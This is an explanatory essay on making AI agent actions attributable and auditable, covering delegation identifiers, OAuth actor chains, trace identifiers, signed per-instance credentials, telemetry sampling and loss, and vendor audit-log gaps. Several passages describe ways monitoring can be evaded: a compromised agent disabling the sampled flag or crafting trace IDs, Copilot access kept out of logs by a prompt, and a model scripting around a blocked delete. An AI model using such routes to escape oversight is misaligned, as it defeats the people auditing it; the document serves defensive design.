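The Common Information Model (CIM) requires seven fields for each event: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the human principal, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as `read` or `write`. The agent field holds a "logical" identity that stays the same across runs, and the instance identifier is optional. A log with only the required fields would distinguish Dana's grant from the compliance team's but would not distinguish A, B and C.

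### What the experiments measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 20 to 500 events per delegation and trace identifiers on 60% to 80% of events. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times and tried three methods of regrouping the events by delegation. B0 groups events by trace, and B1 groups events that fall within a time window of 5, 30 or 120 seconds. B2 combines traces and sessions with time, user, agent instance and tool, which approximates what security teams do now.

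Each cell in the table gives the median ambiguity, then the median recall. Ambiguity is the number of groupings consistent with the evidence. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method finds.

| Workflow | B0 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel reads across tools | 1; 0.06 | 169; 1 | 1,543; 1 |
| Several cooperating agents | 1; 1 | 10,856; 1 | 107,718; 1 |
| Retries after failures | 1; 0.04 | 130; 1 | 1,107; 1 |

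Grouping by trace gave one answer for parallel reads and retries, but it missed about 95% of each delegation's events. The typical delegation there was spread over 35 unconnected pieces in the first workflow and 55 in the third. The other two methods found every event but left hundreds or thousands of possible groupings. Recall also overstates how well they did, because it doesn't penalise a method for including events from another delegation.

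The paper's text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to B0 and a worst-case recall of 0.79 to B2, but its results table lists both under B1, so it is unclear how well grouping by trace handled cooperating agents. The table's version is plausible because each delegation in that workflow produced a single connected trace. Dana's request, as first described, also has one grant and one trace, so grouping by trace would work there too.

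CIM scores a perfect 1 on both measures, but only for calls that pass through the gateway, and Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this follows from its design. The experiments therefore show how badly the alternatives can fail under parameters that Mishra and Sharad chose to expose those failures, but not how often real systems meet such conditions. The simulation's gateway coverage was 80%, so the perfect scores leave out a sizeable share of calls. Mishra and Sharad suggest checking for tools that should have produced events and didn't. This check would reveal a tool that bypassed the gateway entirely, but probably not a single unrecorded deletion among hundreds of recorded calls.

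Mishra and Sharad also ran a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. CIM increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes. It added 0.01 milliseconds to the median call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Queries ran at about the same speed but were simpler to write, with 1 to 3 steps instead of 6 to 14. They expect the overhead to grow in production.

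### Tokens that carry a chain of actors

A call can also carry authority. In OAuth, a widely used framework, an authorisation server issues tokens that let one program use another, often on a person's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the standard known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another before calling the next service.

The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If B impersonated Dana, the tool server would receive a token that looked like Dana's own. Under delegation, the token still names Dana as its subject (`sub`) but adds an `act` claim, a field that names whoever is acting for Dana. One `act` can contain another, with the current actor outermost. B's token might include these fields:

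```json
{
  "sub": "dana@employer.example",
  "client_id": "agent-platform",
  "scope": "customers.read customers.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "inst-b",
    "act": { "sub": "inst-orch" }
  }
}
```

B is acting for the orchestrator, which is acting for Dana. If the tool server had received and logged this token, it could have distinguished B from A and C without using trace data.

However, the standard doesn't require the actor to be an instance. An agent platform typically registers one `client_id` and runs many instances under it, so they all look like one client to a tool server (McGuinness, 2026). *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that an "attester", usually the platform's own control software, give each instance an identifier that goes into `act`. A sub-agent that needs its own token must present its own evidence, and its parent's entry stays in the chain,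 so a compromised agent can't remove itself from the chain by starting another. The authorisation server can't detect an attester that gives A, B and C the same identifier. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and McGuinness has already replaced the draft it builds on, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026).

Even a correct chain leaves out much of what an investigator wants:

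- **The grant.** The chain names people and agents. Two grants from Dana to the orchestrator, with the same scope, could produce identical chains. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose a stable identifier, but for each run of a workflow, so Dana's 30 nightly runs would have 30.
- **The rest of the tree.** B's token doesn't mention A or C, and Prasad and colleagues exclude finding siblings from their draft. A single line of actors also can't show that a checking agent took work from both A and B.
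- **Proof of the earlier steps.** RFC 8693 makes earlier actors "informational only", and servers must ignore them when deciding on access. An error in the orchestrator's entry would therefore block nothing and could go unnoticed until an investigation. As McGuinness, in *OAuth Actor Receipts*, explains, the reader depends on the latest token issuer to have copied the chain faithfully. Several drafts, including *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026), would have each actor sign its own step.
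- **Later changes.** Exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old one and the new one. If Dana's original token were revoked at 14:03:00, B's might still work seven seconds later.

Tokens are also short-lived (one in the standard's examples lasts a minute), so the chain helps on day 40 only if the tool server copied it into a log. Standards for this are unsettled. Minutes from the IETF (2026), the body behind RFC 8693, record that one participant in its OAuth group was tracking more than 70 links on agents and delegation. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also submitted to the IETF, proposes a framework for auditing delegation.

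### SARC's attribution tuple

In *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, every log entry records six things: the chain from the original principal through each agent, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority in force, and the rules that the system checked, with their results.

The authority in force covers only the actions that every person and agent in the chain may take, so it can shrink at each step but never grow. Suppose Dana and the orchestrator may read, merge and delete records, but B's definition allows only reading and merging. If B deletes a record anyway, the entry for the deletion would list "read, merge" as B's authority, which would show that the tool server had relied on the broader rights of the shared service account. Neither a trace nor CIM's required fields would reveal this.

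Besanson also warns against "attribution dilution", in which a long chain of agents makes the link to the original principal hard to follow. To address this, SARC keeps every sub-agent's entries in a tree instead of letting the orchestrator summarise them. A program can check that each entry has a non-empty chain and authority, but this doesn't show that the entry is true. Besanson's experiments used a simulated purchasing task and measured rule violations and delays, not how accurately an investigator could attribute actions.

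| What the investigator wants | CIM event | Token with nested `act` | SARC tuple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grant | Required | Missing | Missing |
| The original principal | Required | `sub` | Start of the chain |
| The agents in between | Optional, through parent grants | Nested `act` entries | Rest of the chain |
| The instance that acted | Optional | Only if the issuer names instances | Only if the chain names instances |
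| What it was allowed to do | Missing | `scope` | Authority in force |

Dana's employer could add CIM's delegation identifier to SARC's tuple and use the instance identifiers from the spawn records in the chain. The entry for the deletion would then identify B, the grant B was using and the limits on B's authority.

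## Why a trace identifier does not prove which instance acted

A log entry that identifies B, B's grant and B's limits is only as reliable as the evidence that B sent the call. A trace identifier can't supply that evidence, because any program that has one can send it again. If the tool server's log has `7c1e…` next to the deletion, the investigator can conclude that the sender had that value, but so did the orchestrator, A, B, C, the tool server and everyone with access to the tracing back end.

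A trace identifier lets investigators correlate records that share its value, but authenticating the sender requires proof that others couldn't produce. The privacy section of W3C Trace Context gives trace correlation as the only purpose of the `traceparent` and `tracestate` headers. Its security section warns that an attacker could send a public service forged trace identifiers that collide with real ones and make the monitoring data unusable. One protection it suggests is to treat authenticated and unauthenticated requests differently, so the authentication has to come from something other than these headers.

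Baggage is even less trustworthy. W3C lets any system that receives the header change it before passing it on, and tells receivers to treat it as potentially malicious data. If a service copied `userId=alice` from the header into its log, Alice's name would appear beside any call whose sender had put that value in the header.

### How a trace can lead to the wrong instance

Suppose the harness runs A, B and C as tasks in one program and keeps the current span in a variable that all three share. If A sets the variable just before B makes its delete call, the call's span becomes a child of `1d4b…`, the operation that started A. Every identifier is valid and every span connects, so no format check would catch the mistake, and the investigator would blame A. The transcripts would expose the error, because only B's contains the request to delete.

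Scripted Claude Code sessions accept the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable, so a stale value can put their work in the wrong trace. Interactive sessions ignore it. If an engineer built the image for a nightly clean-up job during a traced build, and the build's `TRACEPARENT` stayed in the image's environment, each night's agents would join that build's trace. Spans that start days after their root ended would be the clue. Claude Code's event log wouldn't help, because its trace identifiers would come from the same variable. A developer can also set the variable on purpose, and Anthropic's toolkit then leaves it unchanged, so whoever launches an agent can choose its parent span.

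A tool server has just as much freedom, because its software can write any parent identifier in its span. If the tool company's maintenance job had deleted the 4,112 records, and the server had recorded the deletion under B's call `c47d…`, the back end would show the same tree as before. The employer could dispute this account only with its own records. Claude Code puts the tool's name on its spans by default, so a deletion recorded under a call to a search tool would look suspicious, but one recorded under a real call to the delete tool that used a different filter would not.

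The tool server authenticates the shared service account but not the identifiers that separate A, B and C. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, describes shared credentials as a source of accountability gaps and points out that an API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has the key can use it.

Similarly, Anthropic's telemetry does not always identify the person who made a request. Claude Code takes the identity fields on its events from the credential it uses to call Anthropic, so in an application with many users those fields identify the application. Developers can attach a user's identifier to each run, but that identifier is only the application's claim. When someone tags Claude in a Slack channel through Claude Tag, Claude works under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who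 made the request.

The trace is usually right if the software worked and nobody had a reason to lie. To check it, an investigator needs a second record that doesn't depend on the same trace identifier.

### Tying an entry to an instance

Digital signatures can provide such a record. A program generates a pair of keys, signs with the private one and hands out the public one, which lets others check a signature but not make one. For B, the steps would be:

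1. When the platform starts B, B's runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
2. The runtime asks an issuer for a credential. The issuer checks which program is asking, then signs a statement that the public key belongs to `inst-b` for the next ten minutes.
3. B's call to the tool server includes the credential and a signature made with the private key.
4. The tool server checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, and the call's signature against the public key in the credential.
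5. The tool server writes the identifier that it has just verified into its log.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, covers the second step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standards that NIST might apply to agents. A SPIFFE credential contains a name such as `spiffe://employer.example/record-cleaner`. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, runs a helper on each machine. When a program requests a credential, the helper uses the operating system to identify the process, then compares details such as its user account or container with entries that an administrator has registered.

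Each agent instance can receive its own SPIFFE credential, as the identity consultancy IDMWORKS writes, but the instances may still share a name. Administrators usually register one name for a service and all its copies, in which case A, B and C would have three certificates with different keys but the same name. To tell them apart, the platform would have to register a name for each instance, such as `…/record-cleaner/inst-b`, or the tool server would have to log the certificate's serial number. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is extending workload identity to calls that pass through several systems.

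DPoP, an extension to OAuth, is one of two standards that cover the signature on the call. The client signs a small proof for each request, containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The authorisation server ties the token to the client's key when it issues it, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, and an MCP server normally receives every call as a POST to one address. A DPoP proof from B would therefore show that B's key was used for some call to the tool server at 14:03:06, but not whether that call was a harmless search.

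HTTP message signatures let the client choose which parts of the request to sign, including a digest of the body. In an MCP call the body contains the tool's name, the filter and, in `_meta`, the `traceparent`. If B's signature covered that digest, the holder of B's key would have vouched for the trace identifier. Signing the `traceparent` header is less practical, because any proxy that adds its own span changes the header and breaks the signature.

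The fifth step is easy to neglect. A server can verify a credential perfectly and still log only the service account. A useful entry would keep what the server checked apart from what it merely received:

```
time=14:03:07.0  action=customers.delete  count=4112
verified.instance=inst-b  verified.issuer=agent-platform  verified.key=Zk3f…
received.trace=7c1e…      received.span=c47d…
```

### What a valid signature leaves open

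A valid signature shows that somebody used B's private key. If the key was in a file in the sub-agents' shared sandbox, A or C could have read it. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied key is useful, but two minutes was long enough for this deletion.

*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, would deal with copying by keeping keys in hardware, such as a security chip that signs on request and never releases the key. It points out that OAuth client credentials authenticate an application, not the particular hardware running it. Hardware is the wrong thing to identify in Dana's case, though. If A, B and C ran on one machine, all three could use its chip to sign. On a rented virtual machine that lasts 15 minutes, it is unclear what the chip would identify.

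Without copying anything, an attacker who controls the machine can have B's runtime sign whatever they like while B is running, and can mislead SPIRE's helper about which process is making a request.

Even without an attacker, it is harder to tell which agent acted when several share a process, because SPIRE can identify only the process. The harness can hold a separate key for each agent and pick one for each call, but a bug that mixes up the current span could also mix up the keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the actor that chooses an action and the runtime that holds the credentials may be distinct entities. The tool server authenticates the runtime and must trust it to know which model conversation produced the call. Running each sub-agent as its own process, under its own user account, would let the operating system enforce the separation.

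The issuer can also be wrong, since a faulty platform could give `inst-b`'s credential to C. The tool company can still show that the employer's issuer vouched for the caller, so the employer can't easily deny that the call came from its platform. Security engineers call this non-repudiation. But if the platform issued the credential to the wrong sub-agent, the employer can't rely on the credential to identify which one was responsible.

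### Who fills in the identity field

The agent, a gateway that all calls pass through, or the service that receives the call can record in a log entry which instance acted. The table shows which instance each would record in several situations that begin with a call B made or appeared to make. It assumes the gateway accepts bearer tokens (tokens that work for anyone holding them) and the receiving service requires signed requests.

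| Situation | Asserted by the agent | Bound by a gateway | Verified by the receiving service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's runtime sends A's label by mistake | A, wrongly | B | B |
| Planted text persuades B to call itself A | A, wrongly | B | B |
| B's call bypasses the gateway | B | No entry | B |
| A thief uses B's token | Whatever the thief writes | B, wrongly | No deletion, because the service refuses the call |
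| A thief copies B's private key as well | Whatever the thief writes | B, wrongly | B, wrongly |
| A, B and C share one credential | B, if the label is right | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| The receiving service falsifies its log | Whatever the service writes | B, in the gateway's log | Whatever the service writes |

A gateway is much better than the agent's own label, because it can discard what the agent sent and record the identity of the connection the call came through. But the service behind it often sees only the gateway's account, so the instances can be told apart only in the gateway's log. Verification by the receiving service works whichever route the call takes. The last row is still a reason to keep a gateway, or to have the service store B's signature, which outsiders could check themselves.

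The row on shared credentials applies to Dana's employer, where only the agent's label distinguishes the three. The label is worth logging even though nobody can verify it.

### Session names in cloud logs

Cloud providers already have a partial answer to this problem. On AWS, a program can assume a role, which is a set of permissions with no fixed user, and the Security Token Service (STS) returns credentials that expire. The caller must give each session a name. CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS, then includes that name with each call. Suppose the customer records were in an AWS table and the sub-agents deleted them directly. Part of the entry might be:

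```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/customer-tidy/inst-b",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEB",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "dana" }
}
```

AWS checks that each call is signed with the session's secret. This verifies the session, but the caller can choose any name for it unless the role's policy restricts the choice. If each sub-agent assumes the role for itself, `inst-b` is B's own assertion. If the platform assumes the role once per instance and hands over only the resulting credentials, B can't rename that session, and the platform has bound the name as a gateway would.

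Source identity is a separate field whose initial value the caller also chooses. Once set, nobody can change it for that session, and it carries over if B uses its role to assume another, whereas the session name can be different each time. AWS intends the field to identify the person or application behind the work, so it is `dana` here. An employer that wants to keep the instance's identifier through further role changes could use `dana.inst-b`, within the 64-character limit.

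If the platform had named all three sessions `agent`, their access key identifiers would still distinguish them. STS issues a new identifier for each session, and CloudTrail records it when the session begins and on later calls. To tell which key was B's, the investigator would need the credential field in B's spawn record, because CloudTrail gives times only to the second and the three sub-agents started within 0.3 seconds of each other.

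CloudTrail keeps its standard history for 90 days, so the start of each session would still be there on day 40. The history does not include deletions of individual table items unless the customer has turned on logging for them.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products, began asking about these problems in February 2026. In its concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be temporary, for instance tied to a task, or fixed, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to achieve non-repudiation that leads back to a human's authorisation. They don't answer these questions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*,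 a conference listing for a session on the project.

*Back to the Future* draws on those comments. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them, and argues that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials and authorisations. It also argues against running agents under a person's local account, where the logs may not show that an agent was involved. Asking Dana to approve each action is a weak remedy, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and the record of her approval would then prove little.

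Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request for information, in which Okta, Cloudflare, the OpenID Foundation and others also called for unique, verifiable credentials for agents. Several of the companies sell identity products. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

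Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity and checking it at every critical operation. The identity is bound to claims such as a signature of the agent's code and model. A, B and C had the same code and model, so those claims would match and only the unique identity would separate them. The coalition expects audit trails to tie actions to identities "unambiguously", which is too strong where agents share a process or somebody can copy a key.

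Practical guidance is still some way off. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series in October. But NCCoE's page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") still lists the project as soliciting comments. The project's concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase and concentrates on companies that control both their agents and the systems those agents use. Dana's employer controls its agents but not the tool server, so such guidance would cover only part of its problem.

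### Are per-instance credentials too expensive?

Generating a key and signing a request each take well under a millisecond on an ordinary server, while a model often needs seconds to reply. A company that started 100,000 agent instances a day would issue only a little more than one credential per second.

Sub-agents can have separate identities and still share permissions, as on AWS, where many sessions use one role. A, B and C could have the same permissions and different names, and their credentials would expire without anyone having to clean up. This answers a better objection to separate identities, which is the work of setting up and later removing permissions for thousands of sub-agents that last two minutes.

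The main difficulty is changing the software at both ends. Many harnesses would have to stop running sub-agents on shared credentials, and many databases accept only an account and a password. For an old database, a gateway could hold the password, verify each instance itself and log which one made each call. This is weaker than having the database verify instances, but the database would not have to change.

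An employer could also start with the tools that delete records, send messages or spend money, and let sub-agents keep reading through the shared account. If a planted note had caused the deletion, the tool company's log would then show that instance B deleted the records, but not that B had read the note.

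## Sampled telemetry and complete audit records

A verified instance identifier helps only if the entry containing it still exists on day 40. Tracing systems discard many spans to save money and lose others when programs crash or connections fail. Engineers can accept these gaps because they mostly want to know how a system usually behaves, but an investigator needs the record of one particular deletion.

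Sampling means keeping some traces and dropping the rest. A "sampled" trace is one that the system kept, though OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that people sometimes use the term the other way around. It suggests sampling for systems that produce 1,000 or more traces a second, or whose traces mostly show healthy requests that look alike. At high volumes, 1% of the traces can represent the other 99% very accurately.

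### Head sampling and the sampled flag

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, usually based on the trace identifier and a chosen percentage. This is efficient and easy to configure, but the decision can't take into account anything that happens later in the trace. At a 1% rate, the system would be no more likely to keep the trace of B's deletion than the trace of a harmless lookup.

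The same rate works well for faults that recur. If planted text had caused 300 such deletions in separate traces, a 1% sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

Each caller passes its sampling decision in the sampled flag, the last field of `traceparent`. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, its libraries by default keep every trace they start and follow the caller's flag for traces they join. If Dana's employer kept 1% of its traces and the tool company used the default, 99 out of 100 calls would arrive with the flag off, and the tool server would export no spans for them either.

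The libraries still generate span identifiers for dropped traces so that other logs can use them. On day 40, the tool server's log might contain `7c1e…` even though no back end has any spans from that trace. The identifier would still show which log entries belong together, but the chain of parents that distinguishes A, B and C would be gone.

W3C treats the sampled flag as a recommendation because a caller may be malicious or faulty, and the receiver may be too busy to record everything. A tool company that wants evidence has good reason not to rely on the flag, since a compromised agent could turn it off on its own calls, and a server with default settings would then drop the spans for those calls.

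### Consistent probability sampling

If the employer, the tool company and the company that hosts the database each keep 10% of traces and choose them independently, all three parts of the deletion's trace survive one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In another 27% of cases, only one or two parts survive, so the investigator gets an incomplete trace.

Consistent probability sampling avoids this by having every participant use the same random number for a given trace. In OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, this number, *R*, is normally the last 56 bits of the trace identifier. To keep a share *p* of traces, a participant calculates a threshold, *T* = (1 − *p*) × 2^56, and keeps a span if *R* is at least *T*. A lower rate gives a higher threshold, so any trace kept at one rate is also kept at every higher rate. If all three companies keep 10% this way, one trace in ten is complete.

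Dana's trace identifier ends in `3307ab51f0c9d2`, which is about a fifth of the way through the possible range.

| Share kept | Threshold begins with | Dana's trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | `fd70a4` | Dropped |
| 10% | `e66666` | Dropped |
| 50% | `800000` | Dropped |
| 81% | `30a3d7` | Kept |

Any program that can choose its own trace identifier can exploit this rule, because an identifier that ends in 14 zeros falls below every threshold except the one for keeping everything.

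When services sample traces at different rates, the lowest rate limits how many traces are complete. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a website's front end keeps every span, a storage service keeps one trace in ten and a cache keeps one in a thousand, so only one trace in a thousand contains spans from all three.

Companies can't yet count on this consistency. The specification still has "Development" status, and OpenTelemetry never fully defined the algorithm of the older sampler that many systems use, so libraries in different languages may make different sampling decisions for the same trace. Library makers must leave that sampler unchanged until at least 1 January 2027.

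### Tail sampling

Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace's spans have arrived, then applies rules to them. An operator can keep every trace that contains an error, runs slowly or has a particular attribute. This catches many of the traces that engineers want, but a rule that looks for errors would miss B's deletion because it produced none. The tool server accepted the call, deleted 4,112 records and replied within a second, and Claude Code marks a tool's execution span as an error only when it records a failure.

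A better rule would keep every trace that includes a call to the delete tool. But someone would have to anticipate each dangerous action, and the rule would miss a deletion made by a script. A rule that looked for unusually large deletions would need the span to include the number of records, which OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents leave out by default.

Agents may also run for longer than these samplers wait. An example configuration in OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* waits 30 seconds before deciding. Dana's request took 159 seconds, so a sampler with that setting would have decided whether to keep the trace based only on its opening part. The sampler also has to hold all the waiting traces in memory, and OpenTelemetry warns that an overloaded tail sampler may have to fall back on a method that needs less computation.

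One company's sampler also cannot apply its rules to spans that another company does not share. Even if the employer's sampler kept Dana's trace, the tool company might already have dropped its part.

### Spans and events that get lost

Even a company that keeps 100% of its traces can lose some data. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code exports spans and log events every five seconds and holds them in a buffer between exports. The buffer is lost if somebody kills the process. Even when the process exits normally, it has only a short time to send the rest, so a slow receiver can still cause losses. If the employer's machine had shut down three seconds after the deletion, the only local record of B's call might have been in that buffer.

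By default, if the receiving service is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code discards the telemetry without reporting an error to the application, and the agent keeps running. A company could run agents for weeks before anyone noticed that no telemetry had arrived. A setting makes Claude Code report these errors, and shorter export intervals reduce how much telemetry a crash can destroy.

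Configuration can also cause telemetry to be lost. Claude Code can run a script that supplies the login details for the service receiving its telemetry. Anthropic says that if this script fails, the service receives nothing from the session until the script works again. A settings file in a code repository can turn traces or logs off unless a higher-priority setting prevents it, although it can't turn telemetry on. Anyone who can edit that file could therefore disable a log before an agent starts work.

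OpenTelemetry's libraries drop spans when they can't send them fast enough. In the Go library's *batch_span_processor.go*, the queue holds 2,048 spans by default, and the library discards new ones when the queue is full. If a tool server produced 100 spans a second and lost its connection, it would start dropping them after about 20 seconds. A developer can make the program wait instead, but this slows down the service.

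An entry can also lack its most useful part. Even when an operator has turned on tool input logging, Claude Code cuts each value in a log event after 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000. If B had sent the delete tool a comma-separated string of 4,112 seven-digit record numbers, the event would contain only the first 64.

### What makes an entry an audit record

An audit log needs an entry for every relevant action, so its operator has to define which actions are relevant. Nian and colleagues include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents, but not everything that happens inside the model.

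Timing matters as well. If the harness writes its entry after the deletion and crashes in between, the records are gone and nothing shows why. If it writes the entry first and then crashes, the log contains a deletion that may never have happened, but the investigator knows to check. A harness can therefore write one entry before each call and another when it receives the result:

```
14:03:06.8  entry=211  instance=inst-b  action=customers.delete
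            filter="duplicate = true"  trace=7c1e…  span=c47d…
14:03:07.9  entry=212  completes=211  result=ok  count=4112
```

If entry 212 is missing, only the tool server or the database can show whether the deletion happened. A database can save the deletion and its log entry in a single transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. The harness can't do this, because the records being deleted are in a different system from its log.

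Claude Code's events have a similar structure. It logs one event when a person or rule permits a tool call and another after the tool has run, both with the same call identifier. Both events pass through the five-second buffer, so a crash can destroy them. Anthropic suggests forwarding such events to a company's security monitoring system as an audit trail. They are useful there, but they aren't a complete audit record, because the entry for an action that took effect can be lost.

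### When the log can't accept an entry

Audit systems also need a rule for what happens when they fail to write a record. In Linux, whose audit entries distinguish one process from another, the administrator chooses one of three responses, described in ManKier's *audit_set_failure*. The manual page *auditctl(8)* lists the conditions that can trigger the chosen response, including a full queue, a shortage of kernel memory and too many messages per second.

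| Setting | What the kernel does |
| --- | --- |
| 0, silent | Skips the record and continues |
| 1, printk (default) | Writes the record to the ordinary system log |
| 2, panic | Halts, so that nobody can use the machine after it has lost audit events |

The manual expects secure environments to want the last setting. Before it resorts to any of these, the kernel waits for space in the queue, for up to 60 seconds by default, and it counts the records it has lost. Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, explains that even the strictest setting covers only failures in the kernel. Separate settings determine how the logging program handles its own errors, such as a full disk.

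Stopping agents when the audit log fails prevents unrecorded actions, but it makes the log a single point of failure. Anyone who could overload the log could halt every agent in the company, and an agent that stops halfway through merging two customers' records may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. If agents keep running, an attacker who disables the log can act unrecorded.

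When the audit log fails, a harness has less drastic options than a kernel panic. It can pause one agent and keep its context until the log recovers, while everything else on the machine continues. It can also block each deletion, payment or message until its log entry is saved, but let reads continue for a while and mark the gap in the log. A planted note that B read during the gap would then be harder to find.

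Whatever the rule is, something outside the model has to enforce it. If the harness answers a delete call with "logging unavailable", the model may write a script that deletes the records another way. The enforcement would also have to stop that script from using the service account.

### The five conditions

An investigator needs more from a log than completeness. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions for a defensible audit and argue that an audit lacking any of them is incomplete or can't be trusted.

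| Condition | Question | A gap in Dana's case that would break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has the delete call but not the filter |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Which component, or chain of them, was responsible? | The entry names only the service account |
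| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The log's operator could change entries without detection |

A small omission does the most damage to policy checkability. Suppose the employer requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 100 records. If the log has no approval field, an investigator can't tell a deletion that nobody approved from one that Dana approved. Logging more events doesn't help, because the new entries lack the field too. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if every entry relevant to a rule lacks a field the rule depends on, the record can't show whether anyone complied.

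They admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be required. It is useful in practice because the employer can list its rules, work out which fields each one needs, and check the log's format before an incident. The result applies only to the log, so an email in which Dana approved the deletion could still answer the question.

Nian and colleagues' definition of an auditable system uses minimum scores on measures such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, but they give no guidance on where to set those minimums. A log that contained only the actions in a 1% sample would score about 0.01 on the share of actions recorded. Nian and colleagues also offer no formal proof that the five conditions are sufficient, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

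### What it costs to check every call

The usual objection to recording every action before it happens is the overhead. Nian and colleagues measured this overhead with Aegis, their open-source tool. Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans the arguments for signs of danger and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record.

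Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. At the median, 40 calls would add about a third of a second in total, while a model often takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. The published breakdown covers extracting the arguments, a network round trip, the scan and the policy check, but doesn't list the wait for the record to reach a disk. The test also made its calls one after another, so it doesn't show how the tool performs when hundreds of agents use it at once.

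Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set but also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If that rate held for an agent's ordinary work and the errors were independent, an agent making 40 calls would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm. These false alarms are a drawback of blocking, and an employer that only wanted a record could save each call and let it through.

Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of agents above it. In Dana's case, a spawn record would have to supply the rest of the chain.

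### Gaps in vendors' audit logs

Customers of large software companies usually rely on the vendor's audit log and can't see how it works. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without the expected audit entry. When someone asks Copilot to summarise a document, the log normally shows that Copilot opened it on that person's behalf. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to keep this access out of the log. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, the system still generated an entry, but it was empty.

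Korman noticed that the log was unreliable while testing a product that depended on it, not while trying to defeat the log, so ordinary users could have caused the same gap by accident. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" and completed a fix on 17 August. It didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to tell customers either. A few days after the fix, Tony Redmond (2025) confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records again included the files Copilot had used.

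Korman's objection to the silence is strong. A fix changes only later log entries, so an investigator looking at June 2025 might still take a missing entry as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file. Companies with legal duties to track access to medical records had particular reason to know about the gap. The link's effect also suggests that Copilot's log entry depended on how it presented its answer. A service that logs each file when opening it wouldn't have this weakness.

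*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of administrative change that its documentation listed as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the result without creating the log entries for those changes. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October 2025. In later tests, two of the four were logged only sometimes or not at all, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

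Knowles found the gap by creating a test agent, making each documented change, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with the documentation. Dana's employer could run a similar check every day, with a test sub-agent that deletes one dummy record. A missing entry would trigger an alarm within a day, whereas OpenAI's missing audit events went unnoticed for about three months.

### Two streams

Sampling makes the most sense for companies with enormous traffic, which few agent systems have. A company that ran 100,000 agent tasks a day would start a little more than one trace a second, while OpenTelemetry suggests sampling at 1,000 a second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against any sampling of calls to language models and agents. Agent traces can be very large, though, because each model request may include a long context.

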